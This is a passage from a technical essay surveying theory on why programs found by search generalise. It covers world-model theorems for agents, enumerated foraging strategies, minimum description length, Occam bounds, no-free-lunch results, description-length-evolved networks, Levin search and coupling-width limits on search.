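| 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.046 |

Longer goals can therefore make up for lower competence. An agent that succeeds a tenth as often as a perfect one, but on goals with 1,000 attempts, has to reflect p as accurately as a perfect agent limited to goals with 100. Rare events are an exception. If *s′* follows only once in a million attempts, an error of 0.01 is far larger than p, so the agent may treat the event as impossible.

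Performing well on short goals doesn't require a model of the environment. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for every goal that its first action must achieve immediately, while its choices reveal nothing useful about the probabilities of each action's outcomes. The agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work.

They also tested the method on agents to which the theorem's guarantee did not apply, because every agent failed completely on some goals. The agents had learned from records of random behaviour in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, at about the rate the theorem would predict.

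The original theorem covers only agents that never choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that do, provided that δ is below 0.5. The limit is needed because an agent that tosses a fair coin between "at most k" and "more than k" succeeds half the time, whatever p is, so it always does at least half as well as a perfect agent without knowing p. If δ is 0.2, however, the agent must favour the likelier goal whenever that goal's chance is above 62.5 per cent, so p can again be estimated from where the agent switches. The paper also extends the result to environments that the agent can only partly observe.

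In these theorems, "contain" means that the probabilities can be worked out from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show the agent uses the probabilities to plan. Because the theorems concern only choices, they, like any other test of outputs, don't guarantee that the program has matching parts or regular text. The later experiments on step-by-step selection address whether frequently changing goals encourage separate parts.

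In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, 2,000 transition probabilities are enough to work out a best action for any goal. If a perfect agent breaks ties by a fixed rule, its table of choices can therefore have a short description, however many goals it covers. An imperfect agent's choices may be less regular. In the example with 10 attempts and a δ of 0.5, it may pick either goal when k is 6 or 7, and over many such choices its picks could form a sequence with no shorter description.

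The knowledge an agent needs also depends on what varies. Richens and colleagues point out that if two variables change together at each step, an agent can perform perfectly on every goal without knowing which causes the other, but it does need to know this if it has to cope with interventions on those variables.

These theorems are consistent with the sixteen-row example, in which passing the filter gave no information about the unseen rows. They assume an agent that does well on a wide range of goals or in a wide range of altered environments. We can only be sure that a program found by trial and error is such an agent if the filter tested it on that whole range. If the filter tested less, something other than the theorems has to explain why the program generalises.

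### Every small program for one task

Many filters test a program on a single task. In *A vast space of compact strategies for effective decisions*, Ma and Hermundstad (2024) studied one such task by listing every possible program up to a certain size. In this task, which neuroscientists often give to animals, the animal looks for rewards at two ports. In the version they analysed, the better port rewards 55 per cent of visits and the worse one 5 per cent. At each step there is a 5 per cent chance that the ports swap roles, without any signal to the animal.

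The ideal strategy uses Bayesian inference. It keeps a running probability that each port is the better one, updates this after every visit and goes to the likelier port. Doing this perfectly requires unlimited precision. Ma and Hermundstad's programs instead have a small number of internal states, M. Each state specifies which port to visit, which state to enter after a reward and which to enter after no reward. There are 2^M × M^(2M) ways to fill in these instructions, but many of the resulting programs are duplicates, get trapped in some of their states or never settle into stable behaviour. Removing these leaves far fewer:

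| Internal states | Ways to fill in the instructions | Distinct working programs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 5 |
| 3 | 5,832 | 124 |
| 4 | 1,048,576 | 4,979 |
| 5 | 312,500,000 | 263,428 |

The best program with two states is "win-stay, lose-go", which returns to the same port after a reward and otherwise switches. With the probabilities above, it gets a reward on about 38 per cent of visits, compared with 30 per cent for choosing at random. Ma and Hermundstad counted a program as good if it did better than win-stay, lose-go, and 4,230 of the 268,536 programs (1.6 per cent) did.

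They then built small versions of the ideal strategy. They divided the running probability into as many intervals as a program has states, and had the program move between the intervals roughly as the exact calculation would. Only 58 of the good programs, or 1.4 per cent, had a structure they could obtain this way. The proportion shrank rapidly as they allowed larger programs.

So a program can pass this filter without approximating Bayesian inference, but its internal state must carry some information about which port is better. To get a reward on more than 38 per cent of visits, it has to be at that port about two-thirds of the time. The theorems about goals don't require more, because the program only ever has one goal, much like the regulator that always bets at 50 pence and needs to remember only whether to bet.

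The 1.4 per cent figure depends on several choices. It is based on how the programs are built, and differently built programs can behave alike. Ma and Hermundstad compared the behaviour of the good programs, and of 262 others that link them, over sequences of up to ten choices and rewards. Only about one program in eight was both easy to recognise and clearly unlike the Bayesian programs. They also chose reward probabilities that left plenty of room to improve on "win-stay, lose-go". If the ports swapped much more often, the ideal strategy would be hardly any better than that simple rule, and few programs could beat it. The bar for "good" is fairly low, so the count doesn't show how common Bayesian programs would be among those that come close to the ideal, which a program can match exactly only with unlimited states.

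At this pass mark, a search that sampled the list uniformly would find a Bayesian program about once in every 73 successes, though a search with a different bias might find them at a different rate. Ma and Hermundstad also tried a search that changed one transition or one state's action at a time, or added a state. Starting from two small programs, it found a large majority of the good programs after examining a small fraction of the list, because most good programs are one change away from another good program.

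## Short descriptions, sample bounds and no free lunch (1978 to 2026)

The theorems about agents don't cover a program that a filter has tested on only a few cases. Statisticians and computer scientists have worked out when a good score on those cases is a reason to expect good performance on others. The answer depends on how many programs the search could have chosen from. They often measure that number by description length.

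### Two-part codes

In 1978 the information theorist Jorma Rissanen proposed comparing explanations of a data set by the number of bits each one needs to reproduce it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) gives his formula as

L(D; M) = L(M) + L(D | M).

The minimum description length principle is to choose the model M with the smallest L(M) + L(D | M), where L(M) is the number of bits needed to write down the model and L(D | M) is the number needed to write down the data D for someone who already has the model. If the model is a program that gives yes/no answers, the second term can be the length of a list of its errors, because anyone with the program and the list can recover all the answers.

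Suppose someone records whether a shop was open on each of 64 days. A plain table of the record takes 64 bits. A rule such as "closed on Sundays and Mondays" might take 20 bits in some language, and suppose it is wrong on 3 of the days. Stating the number of exceptions takes 6 bits. There are 41,664 ways to choose 3 days out of 64, so stating which days they are takes 16 bits. The total is 42 bits, and the rule beats the table. It loses if the record is noisier:

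| Days | Exceptions | Rule | Number of exceptions | Which days | Total | Plain table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3 | 20 | 6 | 16 | 42 | 64 |
| 64 | 16 | 20 | 6 | 49 | 75 | 64 |
| 640 | 160 | 20 | 10 | 515 | 545 | 640 |

In the second row, the rule is still right on three days out of four, but it saves fewer bits than the 20 needed to state it. In the third row, the proportion of exceptions is the same, but the rule gives the shorter description because it still takes only 20 bits to state and saves bits over ten times as many days. So the principle can rank a table above a true but noisy rule when there is little data.

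### How many tests are enough

Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth published a short proof in 1987 that links description length to generalisation. Call a program bad if it is wrong on at least a fraction e of the cases the environment produces. It passes one randomly chosen test with a probability of at most 1 − e, and m independent tests with a probability of at most (1 − e)^m. There are 2^L texts of L bits, and the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. So the chance that any bad program of L bits passes all m tests is at most

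2^L × (1 − e)^m.

With L = 20, e = 0.2 and m = 100, there are about a million programs, each with a chance of at most about 2 in 10 billion, so the limit is about 0.0002. With L = 60, the limit is about 235 million, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. At this error rate, each extra bit requires about three more tests, so searching 60-bit programs would take about 225 tests for the same guarantee.

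The figure of 0.0002 is the chance, before any testing, that a bad program will get through, not the chance that a program that has passed is bad. If every 20-bit program is bad in a given environment, every survivor is bad too, and the bound implies only that there will rarely be a survivor. The bound also requires the tests to come from the same source as the later cases, which they didn't in the sixteen-row example.

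Simplicity matters in this proof only because there are few short programs. At most 2^k predictors can have a description of k bits or less, which *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) calls scarcity. Any other list of a million programs would give the same limit as the 20-bit programs, even if every program on it were long and complicated, as long as someone fixed the list before seeing the test cases. But a short program has no such guarantee if someone designed the language after seeing the cases, because they could have given a short name to a program that fits them.

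The programs on the list don't need equal weights or perfect scores. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, use a version in which each program h has a weight P(h), fixed in advance, and the weights sum to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error rate ≤ error rate on n tests + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

As an example, they imagine an engineer who tests 100 million models on 20,000 cases and picks the best. They say that, with 99 per cent confidence, the chosen model's error rate on new cases will be less than 3.4 percentage points above its error rate on those 20,000. The formula as printed gives a smaller margin, about 2.4 points.

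The list can also be the candidates that a search tries. If a search draws a million programs without looking at the test cases, the limit for 100 tests is again about 0.0002, however long the programs are. The possible results of a search by small changes are harder to count, because the scores influence what it proposes next. But if we fix its starting program and random choices in advance, the final program depends only on which changes the filter accepts. A search that tries 1,000 changes and accepts at most five can end in about 8.3 trillion ways, so the program it finds has the same guarantee as a 43-bit program, even if its text is much longer.

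A program found by trial and error can therefore generalise even if its text is irregular, as long as the search found it without trying too many candidates. A search that accepts hundreds of changes needs thousands of tests to give a similar guarantee. With fewer tests, there must be some other reason to expect the program to generalise.

### The length of a neural network

It is less clear how to measure L(M) for a neural network. Writing down 100 million weights at 16 bits each takes 1.6 billion bits, whereas the labels of 50,000 images in ten categories take only about 166,000. By this measure, minimum description length would favour a table of labels over the network. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) notes that the success of large networks seems to contradict the principle only under such a naive code, and that networks often compress very well. The classical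 theory doesn't solve the problem because, according to *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), it assumes that every setting of a model's parameters gives a different probability distribution, which is false for neural networks.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, use a code that never transmits the weights. Alice and Bob both have the images, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels. They start with identical untrained networks and the same training procedure. Alice sends a first block of labels, and both train on it. She then uses the network's predictions to shorten the next block, and they repeat this until all the labels are sent. Bob can then train the same final network as Alice. The regret is the number of bits Alice used, minus the number she would have needed if both had started with the final network.

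Yang and colleagues prove that when a network fits its training data almost perfectly, the description length of its trained weights is at most the expected regret. The description uses a code based on how often the training procedure produces those weights. In tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small labelled photographs, the regret correlated at 0.9 or higher with the gap between performance on training data and on new data. Some correlation is expected because each block is new to the network when Alice encodes it, so the regret partly measures how well the network did on unseen cases earlier in training.

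### Most possible environments have no pattern

Sample bounds are useful only if some program on the list passes the tests. If the answers to 100 yes/no tests are coin flips, the chance that some 20-bit program gets them all right is at most 2^20/2^100, or 2^(−80).

The computer scientist David Wolpert proved in 1996 that if we average over all possible ways of assigning yes/no answers to cases, every learning method gets exactly 50 per cent of the unseen cases right. This happens because when all assignments are equally likely, the answers seen so far carry no information about the rest. Goldblum and colleagues point out that such a world would be strange, since even after a million 1s in a row, the next symbol would be as likely to be a 0 as a 1.

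Wolpert and William Macready published a similar theorem about search in 1997. Suppose a search looks for high values in a table, reading one entry at a time and using what it has read to decide where to look next. There are 8 ways to fill in a table with three yes/no entries. With any strategy, the 8 tables produce each of the 8 possible sequences of readings exactly once, so all strategies do equally well on average across the 8 tables. This and Wolpert's earlier result are known as no-free-lunch theorems.

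An average can hide large differences between individual cases. English's *Optimization Is Easy and Learning Is Hard In the Typical Function* used Kolmogorov complexity to show that almost every table is patternless. Fewer than one string in 2^k can be shortened by more than k bits. A table that assigns a 32-bit value to every 32-bit number has 2^37 bits. Shortening it by 0.1 per cent would save more than 134 million bits, which is possible for fewer than one such table in 2^134,000,000.

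English also proved that running a table through a program can change the table's complexity by at most about the program's length. A learner that correctly guesses every entry of a patternless table must therefore already contain the answers, which makes it about as long as the table. Short learners do no better than chance on almost all tables.

High values, however, are easy to find in a patternless table, because they are spread evenly throughout it. By English's formula, a million random draws from a table of 2^32 entries have only a 0.0045 per cent chance of missing all of the top 1 in 100,000. But a search for programs can find a high score without producing anything useful. Suppose the answers to 100 test cases are coin flips, and a search fills in a million tables of answers at random. The best table will typically get about 74 of the tested cases right, but it will be right only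 half the time on new cases.

Regularity can also make a search harder. English's example is a table in which one entry is good and all the others are equally bad. The table has a very short description, but a search has to check half the entries on average to find the good one. So for Mayer's argument to work, the environment must have a pattern, and programs that capture part of it must score better than programs that capture none. Mayer assumed the second condition in his example of the two actions.

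### Why real environments are different

Goldblum and colleagues reply that the no-free-lunch theorems average over environments that hardly ever occur. To test this, they compressed the labels of real data sets with a code that gives shorter codewords to labels that a trained network rates as more likely. The compressed labels, the compressed network and the decompression code together form a complete description of the labels for anyone who already has the inputs. For most of the data sets they tried, which included CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and several collections of tabular data, this description was much shorter than a plain list of the labels. Random labels have at most a 2^(−99) chance of being compressible by 100 bits, so luck can't explain the savings.

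They also found signs that data from different fields share some regularity. They took data like those used to predict airline delays or clicks, turned each column into a pixel, and trained a small image-recognition network on the result. The network's design assumes that neighbouring pixels are related, which was not true of these data, but it still predicted well. A bound based on its compressed size accounted for most of its performance on new cases.

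Published data sets are not a random sample of environments, because people usually collect and publish data when they expect to find a pattern. Goldblum and colleagues reply to such worries that it doesn't matter if a method fails on problems nobody wants to solve. That reply is reasonable for engineering. It also works fairly well for programs found by trial and error, because a strict filter in a patternless environment would leave almost no short programs whose order needed explaining.

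The physicists Henry Lin and Max Tegmark and the mathematician David Rolnick suggested reasons for the regularity in *Why Does Deep and Cheap Learning Work So Well?* (2017). Energy formulas in physics tend to be polynomials of low degree, objects directly affect only what is near them, and the same laws hold in different places. These properties greatly reduce the number of quantities a program has to get right. For a row of 1,000 small magnets, each pointing up or down, a completely general energy formula would need a separate number for each of the 2^1000 arrangements. If only single magnets and pairs matter, the formula needs 500,500 numbers. If the only pairs that matter are neighbours, it needs 1,999, and if the law is also the same along the whole row, it needs two. The three add that many things in nature arise through a series of simpler steps, which a network with many layers can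 imitate.

Simple laws don't guarantee simple data. The position of every pebble on Simon's beach depends on simple physics, but also on a long history that no short program contains. A task is regular only if its answers don't depend on too many details of that kind.

Sterkenburg argues that simplicity depends on the code, so even a regular world doesn't settle which programs count as simple. For example, the rule "yes if an odd number of inputs are yes" is a polynomial of degree one in Chernowitz's count, which uses an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, which physicists use for energy, the same rule on four inputs has degree four, the highest possible. A search biased towards low degree in one arithmetic could do badly in an environment that is regular in the other. Goldblum and colleagues' results suggest that the bias of neural networks suits a wide range of real data,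 but this had to be tested on data because no general theorem about simplicity could show it.

### Networks evolved under description length

*Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lan, Geyer and colleagues, 2021) used Rissanen's total as the score in an evolutionary search for recurrent networks, which can carry values from one step to the next. In most of the tasks, the network read a string one symbol at a time and predicted the next symbol. In the language a^n b^n, for example, every string has some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, so a network can predict where the string ends only if it has kept count.

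The score was the number of bits needed to write down the network plus the number needed to encode the training strings using its predictions. The code for networks listed every unit and connection and stored weights as fractions, so 2/5 took fewer bits than a fraction with large numbers. The search began with random networks that had no hidden units (units between input and output). At each step it drew two networks and replaced the worse one with a randomly changed copy of the better one. It ran for 25,000 generations with 125,000 networks.

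The search used 500 training strings, with n never more than 22, and found networks for a^n b^n, a^n b^2n and a^n b^n c^n that got every predictable symbol right for the next 1,001 values of n. It also found a network that did so on a smaller range of new strings for a^n b^m c^(n+m), in which the number of c's is the sum of the other two. Another network learned to add binary numbers from all 400 pairs up to 20. The networks were small enough for Lan and colleagues to prove that they work for strings or numbers of any length, apart from small errors in some of the probabilities. The best recurrent networks they trained by standard methods got 99.8 per cent of the predictable symbols in a^n b^n right, but only 79.4 per cent of the additions.

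These networks have matching parts. The one for a^n b^n has a single hidden unit whose value rises by 1 with each a and falls by 1 with each b, and the adder has a unit that holds the carry. The parts aren't always the ones a person would choose. For a^n b^m c^(n+m), a programmer might count the a's and b's separately, but the evolved network uses one counter for both, which is shorter.

The comparison with standard training changed the network type and the search method as well as the score. A further experiment on a^n b^n changed only the score. It included two common penalties on the weights, L1 (the sum of their absolute values) and L2 (the sum of their squares).

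| What the search minimised | Hidden units | Connections | Bits per symbol on new strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network length only | 0 | 0 | 1.585 |
| Errors only | 126 | 299 | infinite |
| Errors and L1 | 6 | 23 | 0.553 |
| Errors and L2 | 6 | 33 | infinite |
| Errors and network length | 1 | 7 | 0.258 |

An infinite result means the network gave a probability of zero to a symbol that then occurred. The last result, 0.258, is the best possible. The experiment is close to a direct test of whether Mayer's argument needs James's assumption. The environment was extremely regular, but a filter based only on errors produced a network with 126 hidden units that had fitted accidents of the training strings. The counter appeared only when short networks had an advantage. However, the experiment covered only one small language, and the filter used a limited set of strings.

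The search didn't quite solve a^n b^n c^n d^n, and it failed on Dyck-2, the language of correctly nested strings with two kinds of brackets. Dyck-2 requires a stack, a memory that returns the most recent item first. Lan and colleagues built a network with a stack by hand, and its total of 147,804 bits was better than the 148,497 bits of the best network the search found. The search may have missed this better-scoring network because part of a stack is useless without the rest.

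In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) placed a correct network in the starting population and checked whether evolution under each score would keep it. This separated the effect of the score from the difficulty of searching. The six languages included Dyck-1 (one kind of bracket), nested sums, and a fragment of English with sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep". The table shows the percentage by which the final network's bits on test strings exceeded the theoretical optimum.

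| Language | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a^n b^n | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| a^n b^n c^n | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Dyck-1 | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Dyck-2 | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| Nested sums | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| English fragment | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |

The search without a penalty still limited networks to three times the length of the correct one. Description length also gave the best results when Abudy and colleagues let only the weights change. In a third experiment, they trained correct networks further by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps, and the networks got slightly worse with L1, L2 or no penalty. They couldn't test description length this way because it doesn't change smoothly with the weights.

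Their explanation is that L1 and L2 limit the size of weights but not the information in them. A weight of 0.02234 is smaller than 0.1, but as a fraction it is 1117/50,000, which takes many more bits to write than 1/10. A network can use the extra bits to memorise its training data.

The experiment shows which solutions a score keeps, but not which ones a search would find. The comparison also favours description length somewhat, because several of the planted networks came from earlier searches that used the same score. Even so, description length didn't always keep the correct network. For Dyck-2, the search replaced it with a slightly wrong network of 327 bits. The shortest correct network in the experiments takes 490 bits and encodes the training strings in only about 9 fewer bits than the wrong one, so the wrong network has the lower total. This is the same trade-off as in the shop example.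 If the saving grew in proportion to the data, the correct network would have the lower total only with about 19 times as many training strings.

The choice of code also helped. For Dyck-2, the researchers had added units that multiply their inputs and a function that gives the remainder after division by 3, and the hand-built stack uses both. Without them, the stack's description would have been longer, and it would have taken even more data for the stack to get the best score.

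## Searching for short programs, and what the search costs (1995 to 2026)

Lan and colleagues' evolutionary search missed the network with a stack, even though that network had the better score. A search that tried every program in order of length couldn't miss a short one this way, but it would soon get stuck on a program that runs forever, because there is no general way to recognise such programs. *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (Levin, 1973) introduced a method, now called Levin search, that avoids getting stuck by dividing running time among programs.

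### Sharing out the running time

Levin search works in phases. Schmidhuber explains in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* that phase i runs every program p for at most 2^i × P(p) steps, where P(p) is the program's prior probability. This limit also stops programs that would never halt. If P(p) is 2^(−length of p), a program of l bits gets at most 2^(i−l) steps. Each extra bit of length halves a program's step limit, and each new phase doubles the limit for all programs. In phase 20, the limit is 1,024 steps for a 10-bit program, 32 for a 15-bit program and one for a 20-bit program.

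cybertronai's software project *levin-count-inputs* searches for a program that counts the 1s in a 100-bit string, given three example strings with their correct counts. The programs use a language with eight instructions of three bits each. The shortest solution has five instructions: start from 0, mark this place, read the next bit, add it to the total, and return to the mark if any bits are left. It is 15 bits long and needs 402 steps. The search allowed it 256 steps in phase 23, which was too few, and 512 in phase 24, when it finished. By then the search had made 770,603 runs, including reruns of the same programs, in about a second on a laptop. The program was right on all 200 new strings.

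On a prefix machine, the programs' shares add up to at most 1, so phase i takes at most 2^i steps, and all the phases up to i together take fewer than 2^(i+1). An l-bit program that solves the task in t steps has enough time to finish in the first phase where i is at least l + log2 t. The search therefore finishes within 4 × 2^l × t steps, not counting the time spent checking answers.

The sum of length and the logarithm of running time gives a second measure of complexity, called Kt:

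Kt(x) = the smallest value of (length of p + log2 of p's running time), over all programs p that output x.

A 20-bit program that runs for a million steps and a 30-bit program that runs for a thousand both have a total of about 40. Unlike K(x), Kt(x) can be computed, because a search in this order will eventually reach the best program.

James had wondered whether a penalty on time and memory would weed out short programs that unfold into a big ball of mud. Kt penalizes time, but only mildly. A 30-bit program that spends a million steps unfolding into a big ball of mud has a total of 50, so Levin search finds it before an orderly 60-bit program that finishes almost at once. The mild penalty also adds little to the totals of James's good programs, which spend a long time at the start deriving approximations that they use later.

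Levin's method is optimal in the sense that no other way of solving a given problem is faster by more than a constant factor. That factor is around 2^l, where l is the length of the other program in bits. If that program is 50 bits long and takes 1,000 steps, a computer that executes a billion steps a second could need 36 years or more to find it.

### A hundred weights from three examples

The original version of the counting task comes from Schmidhuber's *Discovering Solutions with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability* (1995). He used a form of Levin search to set the weights of a very simple neural network, a single linear unit with 100 inputs, each 0 or 1. The unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so if every weight is 1, it counts the inputs that are 1.

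The search again had only three examples. They give three equations for 100 unknown weights, so infinitely many settings fit them. Piepenbrock and Brugman point out in their 2020 replication, *Searching for Neural Networks with Low Kolmogorov Complexity*, that gradient descent would change only the weights of inputs that are on in at least one example. If each input is on half the time, about one in eight are off in all three examples, and their weights keep their starting values.

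Schmidhuber's search didn't propose weights directly. It proposed programs that write the weights, which is the arrangement in Mayer's thought experiment, with the program as A and the list of weights as B. The machine had 13 basic instructions, such as adding, copying and jumping, and each program was a list of numbers in memory. The program that solves the counting task consists of four numbers:

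| Address | Number stored | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Write out, as the next weight, the number at the address that follows |
| 1 | 0 | Address 0 |
| 2 | 2 | Jump to the address that follows |
| 3 | 0 | Address 0 |

The machine starts at address 0, which holds the instruction to write out a number. The instruction's code is 1, and it reads the number to write from address 0 too, so the first weight is 1. The machine then jumps back to address 0 and writes another 1. After 100 rounds of two steps each, it tries to write a 101st weight, which doesn't exist, and the error stops it at step 201.

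This program has no counter and no instruction to stop. It produces 1s only because the machine's designer happened to give the writing instruction the code 1. If the code had been 5, the same trick would have set every weight to 5. In James's terms, the program reflects one regularity in the task, that all the weights are equal, and the rest of its shortness comes from compression that exploits an accident of the language.

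Piepenbrock and Brugman searched all valid programs of up to four numbers. They needed 74 runs and found two solutions, this one and 1, 1, 2, 0, which writes out the 1 stored at address 1 instead. Both give the right answer for every possible input.

The original search probably needed far more runs. The cybertronai project estimates that it tried roughly 100,000 to a million programs, though the project had trouble obtaining the original papers. Schmidhuber drew programs at random, whereas Piepenbrock and Brugman listed them systematically and left out obviously invalid ones. They also allowed 10 cells of working memory instead of 1,000 and gave each program more time in the early phases. Their 74 runs therefore confirm that the short solutions exist and generalise, but don't show how hard they were to find by random search.

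In a second task, the unit has to add up the positions of the inputs that are on, so the weights should be 1, 2, 3 and so on. The solution in the replication is a program of eight numbers. It reserves a memory cell, adds 1 to it, writes the result as the next weight, and jumps back to the adding step. Piepenbrock and Brugman then repeated the search with a writing instruction that must also specify which weight to write. cybertronai's *levin-add-positions* solved the task in another language, which has six instructions and automatically runs each program once for every input.

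| Task | Search | Length of solution | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count inputs | Piepenbrock and Brugman | 4 numbers | 74 |
| Count inputs | cybertronai | 5 instructions | 770,603 |
| Add positions | Piepenbrock and Brugman | 8 numbers | 34,341 |
| Add positions, other writing instruction | Piepenbrock and Brugman | 9 numbers | 227,417 |
| Add positions | cybertronai | 3 instructions | 58 |

Counting is much easier than adding positions in the replication, but much harder in cybertronai's two languages, each designed for one of the tasks. The invariance theorem limits how much longer a program can be in one language than in another, but every extra bit can make the search twice as long.

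Every solution in the table generalised from only three examples, and the Occam bound explains only part of this. With 74 candidates, the chance that any program that is right on at most a tenth of all cases passes three independent tests is at most 74 × 0.1^3, or about 7 per cent. For programs that are right half the time, the bound is 74/8, which is useless because it is greater than 1. The three examples were enough because the wrong programs were usually wrong almost everywhere. For example, a unit whose weights are all 2 counts correctly only when no input is on. A language with many short programs that are nearly right would have needed more examples.

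Both tasks also have unusually simple solutions. Schmidhuber's longer account, *Discovering Neural Nets with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability* (1997), claims generalisation that earlier neural network methods couldn't match, but only on "certain toy problems" small enough for the search. One way to reach larger networks is to change the language used to describe the weights. *Searching for Minimal Neural Networks in Fourier Space*, by Koutník, Gomez and Schmidhuber, describes them by the strengths of a set of waves, so that a few numbers can specify a smooth pattern across many weights. This reduces the computation the search needs if the right weights form such a pattern.

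### What a limited budget can find

Levin search tries short programs first. A blind search draws programs in no such order, but it also tends to find only what is simple in its own language, because it can make only so many draws. If each draw hits a target with probability p, the chance that N draws hit it is at most N × p. A million draws have at most a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a target with a probability of one in a billion. So N draws are likely to find a given target only if p is about 1/N or more. By the coding theorem, an output with a probability of one in a million has a program of about 20 bits, plus a constant.

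Some of the order in programs found by blind search is a selection effect. People see simple solutions partly because those are the ones a search could find. A computer that tests a billion programs a second for a year tests about 2^55 of them. If the solutions to a task have a total prior probability of 2^(−100), the same computer would need about 40 trillion years to find one, which is too long for anyone to see the result.

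The target in this argument is the whole set of programs that pass the filter, and the particular program the search finds may be much less probable than that set. In the sixteen-row example, with all tables equally likely, the search takes 256 draws on average to find a table that passes, but that table had a prior probability of 1 in 65,536, because chance filled in the untested rows. Allowing only a few draws therefore limits how much of a program the filter can determine, but doesn't make the rest of the program simple.

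The budget also matters for generalisation, since a million blind draws count like a 20-bit description in the Occam bound.

A search can need far fewer tries if it uses earlier scores to decide what to propose next. *The program is still there* (Silva, 2026) analyses a class of problems that shows this clearly. Suppose a program has 100 yes/no settings, only one combination is right, and the score is the number of correct settings before the first mistake. Each score then shows where the first mistake is, so the search corrects that setting and scores the program again. About 50 of the settings are wrong at the start, and each takes one more score to correct. Including the score for the starting program, the search needs 51 on average, while blind draws would need about 10^30.

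The right combination still has a prior probability of 2^(−100), but the search found it after trying 51 candidates. The small number of candidates is therefore not evidence that the program is simple, nor does it give a strong guarantee that the program will generalise. Fifty-one blind draws would add about 6 bits to the Occam bound. But each score in this search has 101 possible values, so 51 scores could lead it to any of 101^51 programs, which adds about 340 bits.

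### Coupling width

A score can guide a search only if it improves before the program is completely right. Silva measures how far off the next improvement can be. A program has fields, each of which can take d values. A field might specify an operation or which register (a numbered storage place) the operation uses. The search starts from a program with a poor score. A group of that program's fields is coupled if changing only some of them never alters the score, but some change to all of them at once improves it. The coupling width, κ, is the size of the largest coupled group.

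In the example with 100 settings, the width is 1. To increase it, we can divide the settings into blocks of κ and let a block count only when all its settings are right. The search then has to guess each block as a whole, which takes (2^κ − 1)/2 extra scores on average. The total for k settings is

1 + (k/κ) × (2^κ − 1)/2.

For 100 settings, this gives:

| Coupling width | Average number of candidates scored |
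|---|---|
| 1 | 51 |
| 5 | 311 |
| 10 | 5,116 |
| 20 | about 2.6 million |
| 50 | about 10^15 |
| 100 | about 6 × 10^29 |

The budget argument fails completely at width 1 but applies again at width 100. At that width, the scores are no help until the program is right, so the search is about as slow as blind drawing.

Silva also proves a lower bound for every method that learns about candidates only from their scores, including evolutionary search and Levin search. In the worst case, the number of candidates it must score before it finds an improvement is at least a constant times

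(d − 1)^κ / m,

where m is the number of ways of setting the coupled fields that improve the score. The proof imagines an opponent who decides where the improvements are. Until the search has changed all κ fields, every score is the same as the starting score, so the search has learned nothing. There are (d − 1)^κ ways to change all of them, and the opponent can put the improvements among the ones the search tries last. With eight possible registers for each field, five coupled fields and one improvement, the search may have to go through 7^5, or 16,807, candidates. With 54 possible operations for each field, the figure is 53^5, or about 418 million.

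Mayer assumes that partly right changes score better, which is equivalent to assuming that the coupling width is small. The width may be larger for the stack that Lan and colleagues' search missed. The width also depends on how the filter scores programs. Silva shows that if a program gets no credit until it reproduces the whole target, the width for choosing operations is at least the number of operations the program needs. Partial credit can reduce this width.

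The bound doesn't apply to methods that look directly at the data. In another of Silva's examples, a program's output contains a hidden binary number with one digit for each of k fields, and every program except the right one scores zero. Searching by score takes (2^k + 1)/2 attempts on average, or about 524,000 for 20 digits. Someone who looks at the first term of the target sequence can work out each digit in a few steps of arithmetic.

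### Exchanging knowledge for search

A search can also become faster if someone first rewrites the problem so that fewer fields are coupled. The rewriting has a description length of its own, and Silva proves that, under certain conditions, each bit of it can at most halve the number of candidates that remain to be scored. The result for choosing operations is a conservation law:

K(rewriting) + log2(candidates still to be scored) ≥ c × K(s) − O(log N).

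Here s is the target sequence, N is its length, and O(log N) is a correction that grows no faster than the logarithm of N. The factor c is log2(d − 1)/log2 d, where d is the number of operations. It is 0.995 for 54 operations and approaches 1 as d grows. If the shortest program for a sequence has 60 bits, and we ignore c and the correction, a search with no built-in knowledge may have to score 2^60 candidates. After a rewriting of 20 bits, it may still have to score 2^40.

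The conditions are strict. The rewriting must be polynomial in the size of the problem and preserve the score, the coupling and the single solution. The filter must give credit only for reproducing the target exactly. Only one program can generate the target, and describing that program must take as many bits as picking one candidate out of the whole search space. The rest of the program (its control structure and choice of registers) must take few bits to describe.

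Under these conditions the law is close to simple counting. Picking one program out of 2^60 takes 60 bits of information, which must come either from the rewriting or from trying candidates. The law doesn't cover tasks with many acceptable programs, such as the reward task for which Ma and Hermundstad found 4,230 good ones. It also doesn't cover filters that reward partial success. Silva has a more general version that drops the condition on control structure and registers, but it counts coupled fields instead of the bits of the shortest program.

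The runs on the position task suggest a similar exchange, although they don't meet the conditions of the law. cybertronai's language already contained the loop over the inputs, so the search didn't have to find one, and it needed 58 runs instead of tens of thousands. A loop in a program that such a search produced may come from the person who designed the language.

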